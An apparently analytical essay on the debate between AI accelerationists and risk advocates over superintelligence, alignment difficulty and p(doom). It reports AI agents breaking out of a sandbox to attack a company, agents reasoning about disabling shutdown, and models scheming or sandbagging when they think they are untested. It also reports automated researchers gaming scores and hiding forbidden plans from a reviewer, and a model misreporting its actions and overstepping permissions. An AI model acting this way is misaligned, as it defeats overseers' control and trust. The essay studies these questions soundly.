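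These hopes are why he wants AI to advance quickly. He argues that every child could have an infinitely patient tutor and every scientist a tireless collaborator, so he considers spreading AI a moral obligation. His greatest fear is that China will achieve global dominance in AI and use telecoms networks, loans and consumer apps to export its methods of controlling a population. He thus accepts that a lead in AI brings power, but only when a country holds that lead.

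Andreessen's essay came out four months before his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", and the two fit awkwardly because he calls AI ordinary when he wants to reassure readers and unprecedented when he wants to excite them. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, quotes the manifesto's hope for "an intelligence takeoff that will expand our capabilities to unimagined heights". Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) quotes its claim that "We are literally making sand think." The texts don't strictly contradict each other, because a machine might think without wanting anything, and people stay in charge in both.

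The writer Alan Jacobs found the same shift in his marginal notes on Andreessen's essay. Andreessen calls AI tutors "infinitely compassionate" and then, within a few pages, describes AI as only code. He could fairly answer that "compassionate" describes how a tutor behaves and doesn't imply that it has feelings, but a program could then also behave ruthlessly without having feelings.

By 2026 Marc Andreessen had moved some way towards the believers. In May he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AGI had arrived about three months earlier, because models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 were "as smart as a person", according to TechRadar's *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago'* (2026). He still expects the world to change slowly. In an April interview, he argued that utopians and doomers both overestimate the pace of change because eight billion people are messy, according to his firm's summary,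 a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026). In *Beyond P(doom)*, a June conversation (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), he blamed many obstacles to progress on regulation, policy and infrastructure. AGI sounds much less frightening if it is already here and life goes on much as before, but he reaches that conclusion by setting a low bar for AGI, whereas ARC Prize wouldn't apply the term even to the later GPT-6 Astra.

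### Can a system without desires do harm?

OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to contain them, before attacking Hugging Face in July 2026. This doesn't worry Yann LeCun, who told Fortune, "Those agents are doing exactly what they were asked to do," according to De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*. He blamed horribly designed sandboxes full of holes and called such incidents totally preventable.

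If he is right, software with no desires attacked a company because somebody gave it a task and didn't contain it securely. Andreessen gives a good reason to think that AI won't have the hatred or the survival instinct that evolution gave to animals, but AI can do harm without either, just as a heat-seeking missile can hit an aircraft without wanting to. A system that plans how to reach a goal will try to get around obstacles, including any people in its way.

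LeCun's description also omits that OpenAI had asked the agents to take a hacking test, not to attack a real company. METR, which investigated, thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. The agents chose the attack as a means to an end, and risk advocates worry about such choices.

Andreessen wrote in 2023 that almost every bad thing anyone might do with AI was already a crime, so the police could deal with it. That remedy for misuse works when a criminal uses AI to rob a bank, but less well when an AI agent breaks into a company and no person intended it.

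He made a stronger point when he asked risk advocates for a testable hypothesis and a way to tell when a danger zone is near. They had few answers in 2023 but now have some, such as AISI's simulated company network and Anthropic's threshold for faster research. However, he has not said what an AI would have to do to convince him that it has goals.

### LeCun: a different kind of machine

LeCun rejects the premise that scaling leads to AGI soon. In a clip quoted by *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* (2026), he says there is "absolutely no way in hell" that merely scaling language models will produce human-level intelligence. He adds that a model may make you feel as if you had a PhD sitting next to you.

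His favourite argument is a calculation, which IT之家 reported again in November 2026. A typical large model trains on about 20 trillion tokens and the largest on perhaps 30 trillion, which is nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes per token, that comes to 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds up to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two megabytes a second:

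16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

A small child has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest models get from text. LeCun concludes that text holds only a narrow, abstract part of what people know, and that a system has to learn about the real world directly.

The two totals are nearly equal, so quantity can't explain why the child understands more about objects and people. LeCun's argument has to be about the kind of data. He has a point there, since hardly anybody writes down how a wet plate feels as it slips. But bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn, because each moment of vision is almost the same as the one before. Children born blind receive no visual data and still grow up with human-level intelligence, though they do touch, hear and move about, so physical experience may matter even if sight does not. Many leading models also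 train on images and video now, and reinforcement learning gives them practice that no text contains. LeCun could therefore be right that text alone will never be enough but wrong that general AI is far away.

His alternative is a world model, a system that learns to predict how its actions will change a situation. It could use these predictions to compare plans and choose the one that best meets an objective its builders had set, within built-in guardrails. After twelve years at Meta, he founded AMI Labs to build world models. De Agostini quotes him calling this "AI for the physical world". He expects AI to reach the intelligence of a rat, then a dog, before that of a human, which would leave plenty of time to correct mistakes.

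Yann LeCun thinks the desire to dominate is a product of human evolution and doesn't come with intelligence. In Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he dismisses the danger completely. He worries more about regulatory capture, in which big companies use public fear to get rules that shut out smaller rivals and open-source developers. He therefore opposes limits on research, though he accepts regulation of particular applications.

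LeCun can't use Andreessen's argument that AI has no goals, because the machines LeCun proposes would have objectives by design. Their safety would depend on guardrails. Yet he says several leading laboratories don't understand cybersecurity well enough to build a decent sandbox, and it isn't obvious why the same industry would do better at guardrails for a much more capable machine.

### Huang, Sacks and Casado

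Jensen Huang rejects a more extreme idea than most risk advocates hold. On the podcast No Priors in January 2026, he described a "God AI" that would understand everything from human language to proteins and physics supremely well. He said that it did not exist and that he saw no researcher with a reasonable ability to create it. He also complained that talk of doom scares people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. He is probably right that nobody can build an omniscient machine, but AI can do harm without omniscience, as it did when agents broke into Hugging Face.

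Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’* quotes Huang as saying he disagrees with "almost everything" Amodei says. Huang says Amodei believes AI is so scary that only his own company should build it. Huang has the opposite incentive, since his company profits when more people build AI, but neither man's incentive shows who is right.

David Sacks denied the intelligence explosion by pointing to the close competition between leading AI models. In August 2025, while advising the White House, he wrote on X that doomers had expected one leading model to improve itself, pull far ahead of the others and become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the best models were clustering at similar levels and kept overtaking each other. He saw this as a reason to let companies compete. His observation has held up for models the public can use. In November 2026, when Claude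 helped to produce a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, Google's models were soon adding proofs of their own, according to Mowshowitz. But a close race shows only that no explosion had produced a single winner by then. It doesn't rule out that one will start, and METR has since found that Anthropic's unreleased models were improving about twice as fast as before.

Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, treats AI as a new kind of computer system. He interviewed Andreessen about the 2023 essay for *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023). At a TechCrunch conference in October 2024, he argued that lawmakers should first work out AI's marginal risk, meaning what it lets people do that they could not already do with Google or the internet. Until then, he preferred to rely on existing software rules. This is a sensible test, and in 2024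 it gave little reason for new laws. By the summer of 2026 the test gave a different result, because AI had broken into a company by itself, which no search engine has ever done.

People who reject superintelligence don't necessarily want AI to be developed faster. The computer scientist Cal Newport says Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create it, but his essay is titled *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport). The investors' case for speed therefore depends on the benefits they expect ordinary AI to bring people and on their low opinion of regulators.

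### Vast automation without an explosion

The founders of Mechanize expect far more from AI than Casado does. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had all worked at Epoch AI, started the company in 2025 to automate the whole economy. It sells AI developers simulated workplaces for training their models.

In a 2025 essay, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett expect AI to transform the economy mainly by doing ordinary jobs, since companies could then build more AI workers whenever they had money to invest. They argue against the idea that a laboratory will automate its own research and then overtake the world, because research needs experiments and equipment as well as clever researchers, and it accounts for only a modest part of economic growth. Besiroglu told Dwarkesh Patel that calling AI's transformation of the economy an "intelligence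 explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion, since the Industrial Revolution also depended on simultaneous changes in law, finance, farming and trade.

In a 2023 review of the arguments, Erdil and Besiroglu found it plausible that AI able to replace human labour would raise economic growth to about 30 per cent a year, though they thought high confidence was unwarranted. At that rate the economy doubles every two years and eight months. They favour faster AI development because growth on this scale would make people very rich. Barnett's other reason is that it could bring medicine in time to help people alive today.

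Their timelines seem less reliable than their economic arguments. In 2025, Erdil expected AI to be able to fully replace a remote worker in about 2045. Since then, the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, has grown from hours to about a working week. This suggests an earlier date, but Naam's figures for real work are consistent with a much longer wait.

Most economists forecast much less growth. In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel compared AI with electricity and computers and estimated that it could add between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. If growth would otherwise be 2 per cent, the economy would end the decade 8 to 14 per cent larger than without AI. That would be an excellent reason to want AI quickly, even without superintelligence. But the estimate assumes that AI resembles earlier technologies, which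 the Mechanize founders deny.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who coined the phrase "AI as normal technology", point to a different constraint. They think even very capable AI would spread slowly because organisations take years to change how they work. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* (dkalish) reports that Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, conceded that Kapoor's forecast was plausible but thought rapid progress much more likely. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese governments get round slow adoption by creating special economic zones with fewer rules. Whether AI spreads slowly may therefore depend on how much governments want to speed it up.

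### How the predicted limits have fared

Two of LeCun's older predictions were specific enough to test. In January 2022 he said no amount of text would teach a model, even a "GPT-5000", that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, because nobody writes this down. Within about a year, models were correctly answering what happens to the object.

In 2023 he offered a mathematical reason why language models could not manage long tasks. Suppose each token has a chance e of taking an answer off course, and the answer never recovers. The chance that an answer of n tokens is right is then:

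(1 − e)^n

If e, the chance of a mistake on each token, is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer has a 37 per cent chance of being correct. For a 10,000-token answer, the chance is about one in 22,000. The algebra is correct, but the assumption that a mistake is final turned out to be wrong. Models that reason in writing often notice an error and go back and correct it. A model that made one mistake per thousand tokens but corrected 93 per cent of them would get a 10,000-token answer right about half the time.

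LeCun's objections about the physical world have held up much better. When Elon Musk greeted the Riemann proof as the arrival of superintelligence, LeCun pointed out that no car can yet drive itself anywhere and in all conditions, although a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours. He added that no robot can come close to what an eight-year-old does without training, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). One reader replied that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and another that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. Both replies are correct, but LeCun's point still holds if superintelligence means beating the best people in nearly every field.

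Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind makes a related argument in a paper cited by IT之家, that language models cannot replace human genius because they lack its creative leaps. The proof is some evidence against this, but Common Dreams still called it unverified a few days after the announcement, and a mathematician collaborated on it, so the creative leap may have been partly the mathematician's.

| Prediction | Made by | Record by late 2026 |
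|---|---|---|
| Text cannot teach a model simple physical facts | LeCun, 2022 | Failed |
| Errors pile up and ruin long answers | LeCun, 2023 | Failed, because models learned to correct themselves |
| Language models will not give machines a child's physical skills | LeCun | Held so far |
| Text alone will never reach human-level intelligence | LeCun | Open, and hard to test now that models learn from much else |
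| AI has no goals and so will not act against people | Andreessen, 2023 | Failed for goals that people set |
| Companies will sell their AI to as many customers as possible | Andreessen, 2023 | Mostly held, but Anthropic held back Mythos |
| AI will create more jobs than it destroys | Andreessen, 2023 and 2026 | Open |
| The leading models will stay close together | Sacks, 2025 | Held for public models |

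The dispute over jobs is unresolved because both sides have only partial evidence. Common Dreams' *Big Tech GOP Donor Marc Andreessen Claims AI Better Than Human Workers* reports that Meta cut 8,000 jobs in May 2026 and Intuit cut about 17 per cent of its staff, as both companies invested more in AI. Andreessen, who predicts a "massive jobs boom", says programmers with AI are working longer hours than ever. Neither the layoffs at two companies nor the programmers' longer hours show whether total employment has risen or fallen. LeCun advises people to ignore AI scientists, including him, on this question and listen to economists.

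The failures concern what models can do on a computer, while most of the successes concern objects, institutions and markets. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Three AI Pills*, recalls that a couple of years ago people argued over whether AIs would make mathematical breakthroughs or escape from their sandboxes. He thinks events settled both questions some time ago and is frustrated that people still argue about them.

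LeCun has not changed his position. In April 2026 he called the alarm over Mythos "BS from self-delusion". That same month, AISI reported that the model had taken over a simulated company network. Meta, his former employer, has taken the opposite position. Common Dreams reports that Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, wrote in November that "superintelligence is arriving" and that the industry should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

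### "Super Intelligence" in Washington

Donald Trump has also begun to use the term "Super Intelligence", but as another name for artificial intelligence, according to Common Dreams. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. These measures are not specific to superintelligence. Nvidia signed the accord, although Huang opposes a slowdown. The US also calls its new talks with China a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China calls them an "AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

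Some of Trump's supporters use the phrase "Super Intelligence" while denying the danger. *Super Intelligence Doomers Want to Control a Monster That Doesn’t Exist* (Welborn, 2026), an extract from an article by Jordan Schachtel, applies it to the systems people already use. Schachtel calls these a powerful breakthrough that engineers should test and sometimes restrict, and he compares the uncontrollable version to Frankenstein's monster. A search of official documents for the phrase would therefore count many people as believers in superintelligence who have never accepted the idea. Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins is better evidence of what he believes, and it commits him only to the view that a lead in AI brings power.

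## How hard do the camps think alignment is?

People who expect superintelligence within a few years can still disagree about whether to hurry, because they disagree about whether its makers will be able to align it. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody could align it with anything like today's methods. Most accelerationists who take the problem seriously see it as a branch of engineering that is going fairly well.

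### Why it might be very hard

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in a 2012 paper, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence might want to cure cancer or to make as many paperclips as possible. If that is right, nobody can count on a clever enough machine to work out what is good and then do it, which Yudkowsky expected when he was young. The thesis only concerns what is possible, and doesn't imply that bad goals are likely. Nick Land is among those who reject it.

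The second idea, instrumental convergence, is that the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, help achieve most final goals. Suppose an AI agent has a 90 per cent chance of finishing its task if it keeps running, and a 5 per cent chance that somebody switches it off first. Its overall chance of success is 0.95 × 90, or 85.5 per cent, and disabling the switch raises that to 90. The calculation is the same whether the task is curing cancer or making paperclips, so an agent that cared only about finishing would disable the switch in both cases.

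An agent that cared more about staying within its permissions than about the extra 4.5 points would leave the switch alone. Instrumental convergence therefore creates pressure to seize control, and how an AI responds to it depends on what else the AI learned to value in training.

Yudkowsky and Soares think developers have little say over an AI's goals. Developers train a model rather than writing goals into it. The training procedure, gradient descent, makes a huge number of small changes to the model's weights (its internal numbers), each of which nudges its outputs towards a better score. Many different goals could produce the same good scores. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and they ended up with a taste for ice cream, which nobody could have predicted from the selection rule. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a mature AI's preferences to be "practically impossible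 to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

Langosco and colleagues showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* how this can happen on a small scale. They trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran to the right-hand end anyway, because it had learned to play well but not to pursue the coin. But putting the coin elsewhere in just a few per cent of the training levels corrected most of the problem.

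That remedy worked because the researchers could see the mistake and train again. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers can test their ideas and correct mistakes only while an AI is weak. Once it is strong enough to overpower everyone, they argue, a mistake in its goals is fatal, so the methods have to work the first time, in conditions where nobody has been able to try them.

### Why it might be tractable

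Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, machine-learning researchers, published the essay "AI is easy to control" in late 2023 on their website, AI Optimists. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent. Belrose had introduced their main argument a few months earlier in "AI pause will likely backfire", where she called it the white box argument.

Belrose and Pope conclude that AI should be much easier to shape than a child. Parents can influence a child's brain only from the outside, by example, reward and punishment, yet most children grow up reasonably decent. Developers can read and adjust every connection in an AI, reset its memory and repeat an experiment as often as they like. Belrose and Pope even expect gradient descent to remove a secret murder plot from a model, because the circuits working on the plot could instead be improving the model's score.

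Soares replied in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that there is a huge gap between having a model's weights and understanding what goes on inside it. Pope answered that Soares had missed the point, since training changes the weights whether or not anyone understands them. That is true, but gradient descent can only respond to what affects the model's score. A hidden aim that never changes the model's answers during training does not lower that score and only takes up some spare capacity.

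Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, made a similar objection about people. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, he points out that someone can keep a desire secret for years without the brain overwriting it. He also thinks the essay applies only to AI trained like the language models of the time, and not to systems that keep learning as they work. Belrose disagreed, saying the argument holds whenever developers optimise a system's weights directly. Models have since moved somewhat in the direction that worried Byrnes, because their training relies much more on reinforcement learning, but developers still adjust every weight.

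Another reason for optimism is that language models absorb human concepts and norms from human text. A current model asked whether a care robot should lock residents in their rooms to prevent falls will explain why it shouldn't. Belrose and Pope think a model will learn human values and start using them in its decisions long before it can destroy civilisation. Pessimists answer that knowing what people value is different from caring about it. Belrose thinks this distinction makes alignment seem harder than it is. She says that to "internalize" a goal is just to keep pursuing it in new situations, so researchers can study it like any other question about how training carries over.

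### Does it matter how many bad goals there are?

Some pessimists, as *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes, argue that a superintelligence could have any of a vast range of goals, and that only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with human survival. They conclude that, without a good reason to expect training to produce one of those few goals, we should expect it to produce one that isn't compatible with our survival.

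Belrose and Pope reply with a parody of the counting argument in AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Researchers once trained a network to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of such numbers, and an astronomical number of rules fit all 992 examples but give wrong answers to nearly everything else. If training picked a rule at random, it would practically never find addition, yet such networks do learn to add. Bad networks are also possible, since Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some that were nearly perfect on their training data but no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training, starting from the same data, reached 98.5 per cent accuracy on new data.

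The parody refutes the bare counting argument. Training strongly favors some of the solutions that fit the data over others, and the ones it favors have mostly been useful. But researchers know the network learned addition because they could test it on new sums. To test in the same way whether an AI would turn on people once it could win, they would have to put it in a position to win. Until then, an AI waiting for its chance and a sincerely helpful one might give the same answers.

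Belrose and Pope also doubt that AI will have a hidden goal of the relevant kind. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes operation plans and a second program picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If the system considers more and more plans, it will find ones that fool the second program, such as cleaning the operating theatre forever and never operating, rather than start blackmailing the hospital's managers. That is a good reason to doubt that an objective somewhere inside a system will make it scheme. But the patient would still go untreated, and a more powerful system could do a great deal of damage through mistakes of this kind without scheming.

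### Fixing it as they go

The founders of Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, rely more on engineering than on theories of learning. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they write that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, watched what went wrong and fixed it. Cars and aircraft became safer in the same way.

Some optimists about alignment reject the comparison with evolution because natural selection can only change genes, which hold very little of what a brain learns, whereas gradient descent acts directly on the whole network. They think training an AI is more like raising a person, and give the example that someone raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest will reliably come to condemn it too. The example is questionable, because medieval bankers grew up in such a culture and became expert at disguising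 interest as something else.

Barnett and his co-founders also deny that there is only one try at alignment. They expect a long period between harmless AI and AI that can take over the world, during which AI is like Microsoft, hard to shut down but unable to conquer anybody. People can then observe problems and correct them. This is a serious objection to Yudkowsky and Soares, but it would be weaker if an intelligence explosion shortened the period to months. It would also be weaker if an AI could tell that it was not yet strong enough to win and behaved well for that reason, because people would mistake its good behavior for alignment.

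Customers are supposed to motivate this repair work. A model that deletes files or lies about what it has done is a bad product, so companies lose money until they fix it. But that pressure works only on faults that customers notice and dislike. In April 2025, after users complained, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered them excessively. The company said afterwards that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have been one cause.

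*Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope and Belrose* quotes another hope from the 2023 essay, that each generation of controllable AIs can help to control the next, "even to very high levels of capability". One commenter there accepts this if every generation can make the next one want the right things, but not if people merely have enough safeguards to get useful work out of each generation. In that case, AIs might work honestly where people could check the results and cheat where nobody could, which may well include the work of aligning their successors.

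### People who think there is nothing to align

All these optimists agree that a badly trained AI could have harmful aims. Andreessen disagrees and calls the fear a category error, but his position is easy to confuse with theirs because both lead to the advice to keep developing AI. A critic in The Hinternet makes a related argument that much of Yudkowsky and Soares's case makes sense only if machines come to have real wants. Yudkowsky and Soares had already dismissed this issue, answering "That's between you and your dictionary" when asked whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win.

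They are right that a program can play to win without wanting anything, but the critic has a point about prediction. Stockfish never resists being closed, and AI agents would be much less worrying if they were all like that.

### What the arguments predict

Each argument leads one to expect something different from models that people can still test.

| Argument | What to expect from present models |
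|---|---|
| Intelligence and goals vary independently | More capable models do not automatically behave better |
| Most goals favour gaining access and resources | Models that push harder to finish a task overstep their permissions more often |
| Training shapes behaviour without fixing goals | Models behave worse when they think nobody is testing them |
| There is only one real attempt | Nothing, because the claim concerns later systems |
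| Developers can adjust every weight | A little training removes a fault, and the fix carries over to new situations |
| Models absorb human norms | Faults resemble human failings, and a few examples bring out good behaviour |
| Customers reward good behaviour | Releases behave better and better, and companies hold back the ones that don't |
| AI has no aims, so there is nothing to align | Models do not take harmful steps that nobody asked for |

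The last prediction failed with the attack on Hugging Face. The rest have mixed records.

### Training a model not to scheme

Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception, worked with OpenAI on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else. The researchers measured covert action, a broader and more common fault that includes hiding relevant information and deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained two OpenAI models to reason about written rules against covert action before acting, then tested them on 26 evaluations that differed from the training and covered more than 180 situations.

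Covert actions by the model o3 fell from 13 per cent of cases to 0.4 per cent, and those by the smaller o4-mini fell from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent. Belrose and Pope would predict a reduction this large, about thirtyfold, in situations the models had not trained on. If the 0.4 per cent rate held in ordinary use, an agent that did a million tasks would still act covertly about 4,000 times.

The improvement might not hold, because the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the models took fewer covert actions if they believed they were in a test and more if they did not. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models recognising tests, as the pessimists would expect, but nobody has worked out how much.

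A second experiment from 2025 gives the optimists better support. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to identify it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Access to an AI's internals seems to be an advantage, as Belrose and Pope say, although Anthropic had planted a single objective and the teams knew there was something to look for.

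### Letting AI do the alignment research

In August 2026 Anthropic tested whether AI can help align AI. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's rules). Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, checked the score and tried again. They were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

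For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 60 to 80 per cent honest answers has closed half the gap to 100. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across three to five benchmarks, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. Methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions were disqualified.

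For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger, and did better in almost every comparison when another AI probed the models in open-ended conversations. But when agents worked towards a single benchmark, the fix did not generalise. Both camps can find support in these results, because varied training improves behaviour in general while narrow training produces a model that is good at the test.

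Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience of AI safety research to spend up to eight hours each on an idea. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people had offered one. The comparison favored the agents, because they could revise their work and the people couldn't, and because the winning method was the best of roughly 150. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a person $150, so the agents can be useful without being better than people.

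The mitigation was only partial. In side experiments on flattery, the researchers compared the complete system with stripped-down versions and found that it had closed only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap.

The most relevant trial for the optimists' hope about successive generations used a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some but not most of its alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet raised the model's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Published methods for other models had used hundreds of thousands of examples or more. A model of this kind seems to need little further training to behave well, as one would expect if it had already absorbed human norms. The researchers did not test whether the improvement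 would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

The automated researchers also cheated, and monitors caught them in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. In ten it built training data to imitate the benchmark, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some attempts involved more than one of these. None of the cheats became a reported result. The reviewer that confirmed the cases was Claude Opus 4.8, so the count relies on an AI model's judgement of AI behaviour.

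The experiment worked because every fault had a benchmark. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much alignment research has no such clear measure of success and is hard for people to supervise. AIs doing this research could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other AIs notice, even if no AI attempts sabotage. Developers would then release a misaligned system believing they had aligned it. Chen and colleagues accept this limit on their own results.

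### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes failed to report its actions accurately, and tended to go beyond the task it had permission for without checking back.

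Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also improved on "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before the job is finished. It would keep pursuing a task and turn to outside tools or services, sometimes when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance persistence with staying within bounds.

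That trade-off looks a lot like small-scale instrumental convergence. The harder an agent pushes to finish a task, the more it gains from access it was not given, and the model that was better at finishing was also worse at respecting limits. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since one model can't establish a trend and OpenAI had yet to find the cause. But this case shows that a newer and more capable model can behave worse, which anyone who expects steady progress from release to release has to explain.

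An optimist can see the same events as a success, because OpenAI's tests found the fault before any customer did and the company cancelled the launch over it. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will keep the underlying model, investigate the cause and use reinforcement learning to reward correct behaviour. This is the cycle of testing and patching that the founders of Mechanize describe.

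OpenAI was less optimistic in a report on misalignment quoted by Engadget, saying it did not believe the industry had "solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Tests miss some problems even at a company willing to act on the results. OpenAI had also found more than 50 cases in which its agents took images that users had given ChatGPT and posted them on photo-sharing websites.

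### What would change their minds

Both camps can fit nearly every result so far to their view because they disagree about systems that don't exist yet. Risk advocates can reply that a success on a current model may not carry over to a superhuman one, and accelerationists can reply that a failure may be an early fault that developers will soon fix. Neither reply is unreasonable, but a camp that answers every unfavorable result this way is no longer learning from the evidence.

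In their Mechanize essay, Barnett and his co-founders accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of treating examples such as Claude resorting to blackmail in a test and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" as signs of alien drives, while dismissing friendly behaviour because companies trained the models to be friendly. Yudkowsky himself explained the problem with this reasoning in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. If seeing something would make you more confident of a theory, then not seeing it must make you at least a little less confident. Readers of the Mechanize essay replied that a logical argument about future systems can be sound before there is any data. That is true, but if the argument doesn't depend on data, the blackmail example doesn't add much support either.

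The charge also applies to the people making it. They reply that blackmail and antisemitism are human vices, so these cases support a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives. But people have done almost everything an AI could do in a text conversation, so it is hard to think of any misbehaviour that would count as alien. A superintelligence with the drives of a human tyrant would also still be dangerous.

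Some results would undermine the pessimists' claim that training cannot give an AI the goals its makers intend. Rates of deception might keep falling as models become more capable, including when the model shows no sign of having detected a test. Fixes might survive months of further reinforcement learning. Teams with access to a model's weights might reliably find hidden objectives that nobody had planted on purpose. These results would not settle whether people would get a second chance once an AI could overpower them.

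The optimists would have to worry if the opposite happened, especially if the same fault kept returning. OpenAI's plan for GPT-6.1 Astra offers an early test. If later models built on the same base persist through obstacles but still stop where they should, both in tests and in unfamiliar settings, the fault was an ordinary bug. If the overstepping returns whenever the models become more persistent, or if they only get better at hiding it during tests, patching has not fixed the cause.

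## Why do estimates of the probability of doom differ so widely?

A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Yudkowsky's is close to 100 per cent and Verdon's is close to zero, although both expect AI to far exceed human ability. Some of that gap is real disagreement, but people also use the term for the probability of different events.

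### What the number refers to

According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), people count human extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation as doom. Their estimates depend heavily on which of these they include. Paul Christiano helped to invent the training method behind ChatGPT and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In a LessWrong post of April 2023, he put the chance of any AI takeover at 22 per cent, the chance that most people would die because of an AI takeover at 11 per cent, and the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46 per cent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists his estimate as about 50 per cent, which is close only to the last of these figures.

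A figure also depends on its date and on what it takes for granted. Roughly:

p(doom by 2050) = p(superintelligence by 2050) × p(doom if superintelligence arrives)

Someone who gives superintelligence a 50 per cent chance of arriving by a given date, and doom a 40 per cent chance if it does, has a p(doom) of 20 per cent. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim about the second probability, the chance of doom if superintelligence is built. If they thought a treaty had an even chance of stopping everyone from building it, their overall p(doom) would be about 50 per cent.

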